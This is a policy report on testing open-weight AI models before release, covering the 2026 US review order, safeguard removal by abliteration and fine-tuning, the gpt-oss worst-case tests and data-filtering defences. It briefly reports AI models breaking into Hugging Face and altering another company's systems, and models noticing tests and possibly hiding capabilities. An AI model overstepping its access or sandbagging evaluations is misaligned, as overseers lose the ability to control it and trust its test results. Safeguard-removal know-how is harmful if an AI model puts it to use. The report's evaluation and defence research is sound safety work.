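On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites companies to hand over their most advanced models for a government check as early as 30 days before launch, but they can refuse. According to Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, a nearly identical draft had a 90-day window. Trump cancelled its signing in May, hours before the ceremony, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks told him it would slow American companies in their competition with China.

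The order left the details to a framework, which officials previewed to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the next morning, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the framework would exempt open models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as covering open-weight models made by US companies, which leaves it uncertain whether Chinese models are exempt.

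The exemption may be temporary, because officials told the companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. Nvidia, a major American developer of such models, has an interest in the outcome. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before.

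What has happened since is hard to follow because the framework is secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised the framework in August and had not released it a month later. Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the document is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests themselves but none "to hide how the program works".

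Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, so the companies that knew the rules were mostly the big ones. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models were covered. In early December, it was still unclear whether the administration had added open-weight models.

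Even a wider review might not cover models trained on public compute. The order concerns frontier models, the most powerful ones, and Olmo 3 is far less powerful. Most NAIRR projects are smaller than Olmo 3. The review would affect publicly trained models only if the government set a low threshold or public programmes funded much larger models. A research team planning such a model cannot look up the threshold while the framework is secret.

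### The argument over the exemption

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the exemption is a mistake. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that publishing weights is a business decision that does not change a developer's duty to reduce risk. He cites Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because of an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If the exemption stands, the model that anyone can download would get less government scrutiny than the one Meta controls.

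Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group, campaigned against restrictions on open models, arguing that such models promote competition and let businesses adapt AI to their own needs. MacCarthy agrees and calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea. But the campaign opposed a proposal for export controls and other restrictions on Chinese models, and MacCarthy sees no reason why the proposal's defeat should also have spared open models a safety review.

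MacCarthy reports two main objections to testing open models. One is that a reviewer would be testing safeguards that a criminal can remove in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. This reply is weak, because a company that hosts its own model can monitor fine-tuning and cut off a customer. The Swiss team's practice suggests a better reply, which is that a reviewer can remove the safeguards first and then test the model. If the model cannot do much harm without them, it doesn't matter how easily they can be removed, and if it can, the reviewer finds this out while the developer can still decide whether to release it.

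The other objection is that a ban on a model that failed its review would be unenforceable, since published weights spread around the world in minutes and only law-abiding users would obey. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all within reach of American law. A ban would push a dangerous model underground, where fewer people would find it, and cooperation with China could deal with some of the rest. This is plausible for models that need a rack of expensive chips, but much less so for one that fits on a laptop. The objection is also about models that are already public, so it has little force against a review done while the developer still holds the only copy.

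## What cannot be undone once weights are published, and what does publishing them achieve?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw, monitor or repair other people's copies, or enforce safeguards on them. Authors have little more control over copies of a published paper.

| | Hosted model | Published weights | Published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The developer can cut off every user | The developer can delete its own copy but nobody else's | A journal can retract the paper, but readers keep their copies |
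| Monitoring | The developer can record and review requests | The developer cannot see what people do on their own machines | The authors cannot see what readers do with it |
| Safeguards | The developer can block requests and ban users, though some users find ways round | Users can remove them | The authors can leave out dangerous details beforehand |
| Repair | One update reaches every user | Each user decides whether to install a new version | The authors can publish a correction, which some readers will miss |

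Published weights cannot be taken back, which is also true of much else that scientists publish, but they leave the recipient much less to do than a paper does. Repeating the main training run of the larger Apertus model from its paper would take about 4.4 million H100 GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier, while the trained weights can be downloaded as 140 gigabytes of files.

### Attempts to withdraw a model

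A developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government, which had learned of a way round the model's safeguards, ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Every user got the new filter at once, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

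Microsoft required a safety test before release, but the researchers who released its open-weight model WizardLM 2 in 2024 accidentally skipped it. The company deleted the model for this reason a few hours later. By then several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again elsewhere, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports.

The same thing can happen to models that nobody considers dangerous. In summer 2026, Mage-Flow, a small image generator, disappeared from Microsoft's page on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. A user called M-vdBerg had saved the files and posted an unmodified copy, which the licence allows.

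The Italian data protection authority did not try to remove DeepSeek's weights, though people often cite its action as another failed recall. Its order, described in Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), limited what DeepSeek's chatbot service could do with Italian users' data. Someone who runs the model at home sends DeepSeek no data, so the authority's complaint did not apply to them. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, points out that Italy banned the company's app within 72 hours while the weights stayed on Hugging Face. The case shows that action against a service leaves published weights untouched. WizardLM 2 is better evidence about recall because its developer wanted the model back.

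### Use without monitoring or safeguards

Outsiders can see only a small part of how people use open-weight models. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes how researchers from two security companies scanned the internet for 293 days and found 175,000 computers in 130 countries running such models outside any platform's monitoring. Nearly half were set up to let the model use tools, for example to run code. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the researchers also found hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed the safeguards. The scan could find only machines reachable from the internet, so it missed models on private laptops and company networks.

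Altered models are easy to find. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a broader definition and counted 12,360 repositories linked to the removal of safeguards. About two-thirds of these were compressed copies of other models, and only 3,471 were original altered models. The study also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such a model.

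Download figures suggest that people want altered models, but are a poor guide to how many people use them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found an average of 15,461 downloads per altered model. The tenth most popular had about 2.6 million, so a typical altered model probably had far fewer than the average.

None of these counts measures harm. NPR reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives, but also described legitimate uses, such as security research and simulating terrorist attacks for the police. The counts do show that a developer should expect people to remove its safeguards. OpenAI made that assumption in 2025, when it delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more testing and deliberately trained it to do malicious tasks. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones and released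 it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) notes that hundreds of abliterated versions followed.

Every copy also keeps the original's faults. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, warns that companies that build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, and that its developer cannot make them install a fix. The thousands of compressed copies make this worse, because someone would have to remake each one from the corrected weights.

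Each release permanently adds to what is already available, which also affects how people judge the marginal risk of later models. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up. Even if no single release looked alarming, ten releases that each raised the risk by 5% would raise it by about 63% in total.

### What platforms and cloud companies can still do

Bengio and colleagues think that removing a model from the main platforms significantly hinders many casual users with bad intentions, though determined ones can still find a copy. CEPS therefore wants the EU to place legal duties on GitHub and Hugging Face. At present the platforms mostly decide for themselves whether to remove models, and Hugging Face was openly hosting those 6,000 abliterated models in May. One developer of software for removing refusals told NPR that he was working to keep the software available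 if platforms began taking such models down.

Cloud companies can also refuse to run a model. MacCarthy relies on this in arguing that a ban could work, but accepts in Tech Policy Press that American law cannot easily reach computing facilities abroad. A refusal matters more for larger models. EUROPA's planned 500 billion parameters would take up 1,000 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a user would need at least 13 H100 chips to hold them and would probably have to rent the chips. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would fit on four chips, with some loss of quality. Domyn Edge, the consortium leader's 4-billion-parameter model, needs 8 gigabytes uncompressed and can run on a good laptop without a cloud company.

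Restrictions on hosting would therefore be most effective in the first hours after a large model is released. Most models from public programmes are small, which makes them harder to restrict but also less likely to be dangerous.

### What people gain from open weights

Several benefits of open weights come from the same loss of control. A scientist who runs an experiment on a hosted model needs the company to keep that exact model available. Anyone studying Fable 5 in June lost access for more than two weeks, then got it back with a different filter. A downloaded model stays the same as long as somebody keeps the files. M-vdBerg's copy of Mage-Flow includes checksums, short codes that let other researchers confirm they have identical files.

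Some safety research is impossible without weights. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a model's internal computations mean, need to read and change the numbers inside it. Researchers who design defences against harmful fine-tuning need a model they can fine-tune. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against such fine-tuning as defences added later. An outside laboratory could not check that result with only chat access to the model.

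Companies that host models can give researchers special access, but they choose who gets it. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, who says that academics studying attacks find it much harder to get such access than those studying defence. Hall also reports that after an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in summer 2026, safeguards meant to stop attackers led commercial American models to refuse to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate.

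Open weights also let people adapt a model to a language that its developer neglected, without paying for the original training. There is less evidence on how much speakers of small languages have gained. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that over 75% of those that state a language list English. Many of these may support other languages too, but developers put most of their effort into English. Building a model for a language such as Latvian still takes money, which is a reason for public programmes to fund such models directly, as the EU did with Tilde.

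Privacy is an easier benefit to demonstrate. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can summarise patients' notes without sending them to another company, though a criminal who runs a model locally gets the same privacy. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, listed confidentiality among the main benefits of open weights, along with wider participation in research and a less concentrated market.

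The evidence on competition is fairly strong. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 open models between November 2023 and March 2026. This overstates the number of users, because one automated system can download a model many times. Usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose among many companies' models, is better evidence. According to Hall, seven of its ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. Several companies can offer the same open model, so even customers who never download anything may get lower prices.

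The Fable 5 suspension also showed governments outside the United States that they depended on decisions made there. CEPS complained that Washington had shut the model down overnight without any European say. Nobody could have switched off a copy already running in Europe. This is partly an argument for training models in Europe, though, which a European company could do while keeping the weights private. Publishing the weights would also make users less dependent on the developer. A Portuguese ministry that had downloaded EUROPA, for example, would not need an Italian company to keep it running.

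### The July 2026 letter

Many of these arguments appeared in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on 24 July whose first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. The signatories feared that the US government would restrict open-weight models after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones. They argue that open weights spread the economic benefits of AI, give customers more control, and improve security because more people can look for faults and defenders get tools as good as the attackers'.

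The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights on release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions" but do not discuss testing before release. They also ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to pay for shared evaluation tools, both of which a testing requirement for models trained on public compute would need. However, they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If that means waiting until somebody has misused a model, the protection would come after the weights had spread. A test that showed what an altered model could do might satisfy both the signatories and people who want testing before release.

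OpenAI and Google were not among the letter's first signatories but signed within days. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) noted that Anthropic was the best-known company that had not signed. The list did not include any universities, the Allen Institute or Domyn, so it is weak evidence of what the developers of publicly funded models think.

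Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that the company had never supported a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He doubted that openness necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities.

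Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and could gain from rules that slow open ones. Nvidia sells chips used to run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers for the same purpose. The disagreement over testing is narrower than the publicity made it seem, because Amodei did not ask for a ban and the letter did not reject tests.

### The cost of holding back

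A team that keeps its weights private can usually still release them later. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, a month after announcing that it would delay the release. But a later release does not make up for the lost time. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a model held back for a year could come out after better open-weight models were already available. By then, a doctoral student with 18 months of funding left would have chosen another topic.

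A delay can also become permanent without anyone intending it. If the grant ends and the engineers take other jobs, there may be nobody left to prepare the files and answer questions. During the delay, outsiders cannot examine the model for faults, and other teams may use public computing time to train something similar. Funders can easily overlook the research lost to delay when they decide how long a test may take, because nobody can count experiments that were never run.

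## What can a test find out before the weights are published?

Safety tests of hosted models usually examine the product that customers will get, including the model's refusals, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the company's monitoring of users. Someone who has downloaded the weights can remove or bypass all of these protections, so a test of an open-weight model has to measure what the model could do after a capable, hostile user has modified it.

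Retraining can greatly raise a model's score on tests of dangerous capabilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on long questions about creating biological threats, on which human experts score about 20%. The model as released scored 0% because it refused to answer. After the researchers retrained it, it scored higher than the experts.

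Few developers test a model before release by retraining it to cause harm. When Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) treats such testing as necessary because ordinary question-and-answer tests give only a lower bound on what an altered model could do.

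### The main kinds of test

| Method | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test with safeguards off | What the model can already do | Scores to compare with experts and other models |
| Worst-case fine-tuning test | What a hostile user could train the model to do | The same scores after retraining |
| Durability test | How much work it takes to undo a safeguard | A cost in training steps, tokens or money |
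| Attacker profile | Who might misuse the model, with what skill and budget | Assumptions for the other three |

Most dangerous-capability tests are automated question sets. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has one with 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories. Such sets are quick to run and easy to repeat, but they omit the follow-up questions a real attacker would ask. Experts can question the model freely instead, but the result depends on who they are and how long they have. In an uplift trial, researchers give some people the model and others only an internet search engine, then compare how well they do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices without access. Uplift trials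 come closest to measuring marginal risk, but they take time and require volunteers, and answering questions correctly doesn't show that someone could make anything in a laboratory.

Testers can watch a model attempt real hacking tasks in a controlled environment. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses short exercises that each require one skill, and "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the model must break into over many steps. In July 2026, it and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had offered the model as a hosted service since 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between those dates. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average. GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model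 most capable of hacking, reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5.

The two institutes concluded that the model could attack small, poorly protected company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it access to the network. This estimate of marginal risk was useful, and it was available while only Moonshot had the weights. But neither institute could have made Moonshot, a Chinese company, delay the release, and the test did not measure how much more capable the model might become if an attacker retrained it.

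Testers can try to fill that gap with a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which they retrain the model and then repeat the measurements. This goes further than the Swiss team's tests of abliterated copies of Apertus 1.5.

Durability tests measure how much a tester must alter a model to defeat the protections its developers tried to build in. The amount is often counted in training steps, each of which is a single update of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that outsiders have typically needed no more than several hundred steps to undo protections added after the main training run, even when the developers claimed that they would last for thousands. Some researchers count tokens or money instead, which makes results hard to compare. A protection that withstands one kind of alteration may fail against another, and no existing set of tests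 covers every kind.

All these tests depend on assumptions about the attacker. Zhang proposes stating in advance the attacker's assumed technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Among twelve developers with published safety policies, he found one, the start-up Magic, that described an attacker with three months, $1 million of computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Others wrote only of "well-resourced" or "low-skilled" actors, and Nvidia, Cohere and Naver did not describe an attacker. Most major open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek, have published no such descriptions.

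These details affect what a test result means. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts is no use to an impatient amateur but may be enough for a criminal group with time and money. The profile also determines which tests a team runs. The Apertus team could not have justified leaving out tests on biological weapons if it had imagined a trained virologist with a laboratory instead of a moderately skilled person at home.

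### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, after delaying it for more testing. At the same time, it published the most detailed public account so far of a worst-case fine-tuning test.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who could not have built such a model from scratch but had machine-learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget of $1 million or more. At $4 an hour, $1 million buys 250,000 hours on an H100 chip. That is about an eighth of the 2.1 million hours that the original training run took, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

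The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it hardly ever refused, which did not harm its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be good at hacking. They did not try to improve its ability to do AI research, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was too far from a dangerous level.

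The biology version did best at answering written questions and worst at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where it remained below expert level despite extra training for that task. It scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, on one of four internal benchmarks and lower on the other three. The two models scored about the same on SecureBio's tests.

The comparison mattered because OpenAI had decided that o3 was below its "High" level for biology, the level at which a model would meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it was below that level too. This reasoning holds only if OpenAI was right about o3, which had beaten the expert baseline on three of the company's four biology tests.

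OpenAI also wanted to know what gpt-oss would add to the open-weight models people already had. At first it compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1, which the biology version beat by roughly 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the testing, and OpenAI found them competitive with its fine-tuned model. So the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss fell within weeks. OpenAI did not fine-tune any of the other models, so it probably overestimated how much its own would add.

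The hacking version improved little. It scored about three points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Newer models have fewer of these weaknesses, as Kimi K3's results show, so a hacking result from 2025 is a poor guide to what a similar test would show now.

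Three outside reviewers examined the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22 (METR, 2025). OpenAI counted nine of those as adopted, while METR's own table adds up to eight. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account for approval. OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

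OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither fine-tuned version reached the High level, and the company released the model. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added slightly to the biological abilities available in open-weight models, and that such small additions can accumulate.

The study shows that a developer can learn a lot before release, including things that a test of the finished product would miss. But OpenAI designed the attack, carried it out and judged the results. SecureBio tested a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned, and no outsider repeated the fine-tuning. OpenAI could also use its own training software, which is among the best in the world. A university team would have less capable software, so its attack would be weaker and would make the model look safer than it is.

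### What a good result leaves open

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and that they gave the model only simple tools. Anyone can add better tools after release, and attackers can also become more capable. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how AI coding assistants reduce the skill needed to retrain a biology model, which used to take experience in computational biology. A team testing such a model in 2024 might reasonably have ignored amateurs, but by 2026 that could be a mistake even though the weights were the same.

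Testers have no agreed way to allow for this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that researchers do not yet know how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour. In February 2026 the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He is right, but the tests are still useful, because a team that finds a serious danger can withhold the weights, and one that finds nothing has at least ruled out the attacks it tried.

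Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Some have written in their reasoning that a scenario looked artificial, and a model that notices this might behave better than usual or hide what it can do. Worst-case fine-tuning gives some protection, because testers reward the model for succeeding and do not rely on it to perform at its best without that training. It helps less in studying how a model behaves when it acts on its own, because the extra training changes that behaviour.

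Even an accurate score is hard to act on if nobody has decided what counts as too dangerous. When METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for the High level, the company replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. For specialised biology models, researchers do not yet have benchmarks that connect a score to a probability of harm. A public programme could publish its threshold, but it would still have little evidence for choosing one.

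Outside testers also often have too little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that testers typically get days rather than weeks. UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filters for biological content turned off. Testers in a hurry are more likely to miss a dangerous ability because they have no time to fix a faulty test or design a new one.

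Many testers are also limited to sending the model questions. Charnock and colleagues distinguish this "black-box" access from "white-box" access, which lets testers examine the model's internal computations and fine-tune it. Companies worry that deeper access could expose trade secrets or lead to stolen weights. A team that plans to publish its weights has less reason to worry. It needs to prevent a leak during the test but has few secrets to protect afterwards, so public programmes could give outside testers much better access than closed companies usually do.

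### Filtering the training data

If a test shows that an altered model would be dangerous, the team cannot fix the problem by teaching the model to refuse more often. Some researchers have tried to build models that never learn the dangerous material. The best-known experiments are in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of UK AISI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI.

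The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered text, and the others on text from which the team had removed material on biological threats. A keyword search cleared more than 90% of documents, and a small language model then screened the rest for removal. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the language model and removed every document that the keyword search had flagged, about 8% of the main training set.

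The team measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. They discarded many of the original questions because a model could score 46% just by picking the longest answer. On the rest, the filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, with no noticeable loss of ability in other subjects.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the biology they had missed. The models still substantially resisted learning it after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid an alternative safeguard that the team had added after training.

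The filtered models still did well on questions about biological threats when they were given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. This is a serious gap because many models can search the web. Adding the rival safeguard helped, but none of the defences worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

### What the 2026 studies found

In later experiments, filtering also worked better than trying to remove knowledge afterwards, but results differ on how much protection it provides. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering's advantage grows with model size, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

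*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test. Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, as ordinary language models learn from text. The team, which included UK AISI researchers, trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, leaving viral proteins out of some of the training sets. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at predicting the properties of viral proteins and about as good with other proteins. The effect was strongest in the largest models, though most of it came from a single virus family, the retroviruses.

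Fine-tuning on the missing proteins undid the protection, bringing even the largest model back to the level of an unfiltered one for less than $80 of computing. By the formula for training compute, that took at most about 0.4% of the arithmetic in the original training run. The cost rose with the size of the model, so filtering might be a greater obstacle in much larger ones. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone who already had suitable training text could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for under $100. Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning take only hours on modern chips.

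The team used Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer. They published a detailed paper but withheld the model weights, filtered data and fine-tuning code because these could help someone misuse such models. The largest model took about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP to train, less than a thousandth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so a gate triggered only by training compute would almost certainly not have applied to it.

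Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged *Deep Ignorance* more directly in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), using the models its team had published. They changed the filtered model's weights in a way that took little compute and left its answers the same. When they fine-tuned the changed model on the dangerous subject, it reached 69.3% accuracy on the training questions, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. A similar change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that the resistance measured in 2025 was an artefact of how the weights happened to be written down.

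That conclusion goes a little further than their results. On questions the models had not seen during fine-tuning, the change only narrowed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, from about 15 percentage points to 6. The team also ran each attack only three times and for 293 steps. Still, the study shows that testers can seriously overestimate a safeguard's durability if they try only the obvious attack.

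Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, provides weaker evidence against filtering. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Evo 2's internal computations could be used to predict some properties of viruses without fine-tuning, about as well as those of a model trained on unfiltered data.

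Two other methods may do as well as filtering or better. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way of steering dangerous knowledge into a small part of the network during training, so that the developer can delete that part before release. The resulting model took as many steps to retrain as a strictly filtered one. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training that pushes a model away from a subject. Using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, they found that a model with 1 billion parameters needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up as one protected by filtering alone. If that held for the largest protein model, the cost of an attack would rise from $80 to $1,600. RAND, an American research institute, assumes that even a lone professional hacker might have a budget of up to $10,000.

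Filtering is therefore a modest barrier. It should stop people who would download an abliterated model but would not train one themselves, and it may slow those who cannot easily find the missing data. It is unlikely to stop a competent group with a few thousand dollars.

### Why the decision comes before training

Filtering the training data still has better evidence behind it than any safeguard a team can add to a finished model, but it works only if the team does it before training. A test at the end can reveal that a model contains too much knowledge about biological weapons, but that knowledge is spread through billions of weights and nobody knows how to remove it reliably. The team can accept the risk, keep the weights private or retrain from scratch. Retraining a model the size of the larger Apertus would take another 4.4 million H100 hours.

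Filtering the data before training takes far less compute. O'Brien and colleagues needed a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or about 2,900 chip-hours, to filter the data for a model trained on 550 billion tokens. If compute rose in proportion to the amount of text, filtering Apertus's 15 trillion tokens would take about 79,000 chip-hours, less than 2% of the training time. The real figure could be higher, because their 2025 filter was built for a mainly English collection. EUROPA's planned model will cover 24 languages, and its developers would need keywords and a classifier that worked in all of them.

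The decision also depends on how much scientific loss is acceptable, which no test can settle. A filter strict enough to remove dangerous virology also removes a lot of ordinary virology, and a public programme may be paying for a model that virologists can use. The choice is even harder for hacking, because the same knowledge helps people break into computers and defend them. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* could make the choice easier by letting a team keep the full model for approved researchers and publish a version with the dangerous part deleted. But like filtering, this method has to be in place when training starts.

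If the team behind a fully open model publishes the exact list of documents it removed from the training data, attackers can use the list as a guide to the missing material. The team could instead describe its filter in general terms and let approved researchers inspect the list, but it would have to decide this before promising to publish everything about its data.

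## When is it worth delaying a release in order to test?

Testing a model before release is worth the delay if it is likely to prevent more harm than the delay causes. Economists studied the same kind of choice in the 1970s, in decisions about wilderness and forests, and their reasoning leads to a simple rule for models. With plausible figures, the rule favours testing an open-weight model near the frontier, but not delaying a small university model by a month. The result depends heavily on how much of the harm would happen anyway through other models that people can already download.

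### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to build on wild land. Building on a wilderness can't be undone, but an owner who waits can still build next year. If people will learn more about the land's value in the meantime, waiting has an extra value because they can act on what they learn. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, often shortened to option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

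Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applied the idea to business and concluded that a company should make an irreversible investment only when waiting would cost more than the expected value of the information gained.

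A team with a finished model can publish the weights after waiting but cannot take them back after publishing. Waiting therefore keeps both choices open, but the value of doing so, called option value, can be zero. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that option value can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. It is therefore zero if the team learns nothing while it waits, or if nothing it could learn would change its decision. A team that must publish the weights regardless of the test results gains no option value from testing, though the results may still help other people prepare. Option value is also zero if the team could reverse the release completely and without any loss, because it could then publish first and correct any mistake later.

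Hanemann added that some of these conclusions change when people can choose how much to develop, not just whether to. Similarly, model developers can offer hosted access first and learn from how people use the model before anyone else has a copy of the weights.

### A rule for deciding

Suppose a team can either publish its model at once or test it and publish only if it passes. Apart from the cost of the test and the delay, the two plans lead to different results in only two situations. If the model is dangerous and the test catches it, testing prevents harm. If the model is safe and the test wrongly fails it, the public loses a useful model. Testing therefore pays if:

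p × s × (1 − r) × (1 − k) × H > d × B + C + (1 − p) × f × L

The left side is the harm the team can expect to prevent, and the right side is the expected cost. The table defines each symbol and works through three cases. All the figures are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Near-frontier open model | Same model as a hosted service | Small university model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model is dangerous | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
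| s | Chance that the test catches a dangerous model | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| r | Share of the harm that would happen anyway | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| k | Share of the remaining harm that withdrawal could still prevent | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| H | Harm from a dangerous model, minus its benefits | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
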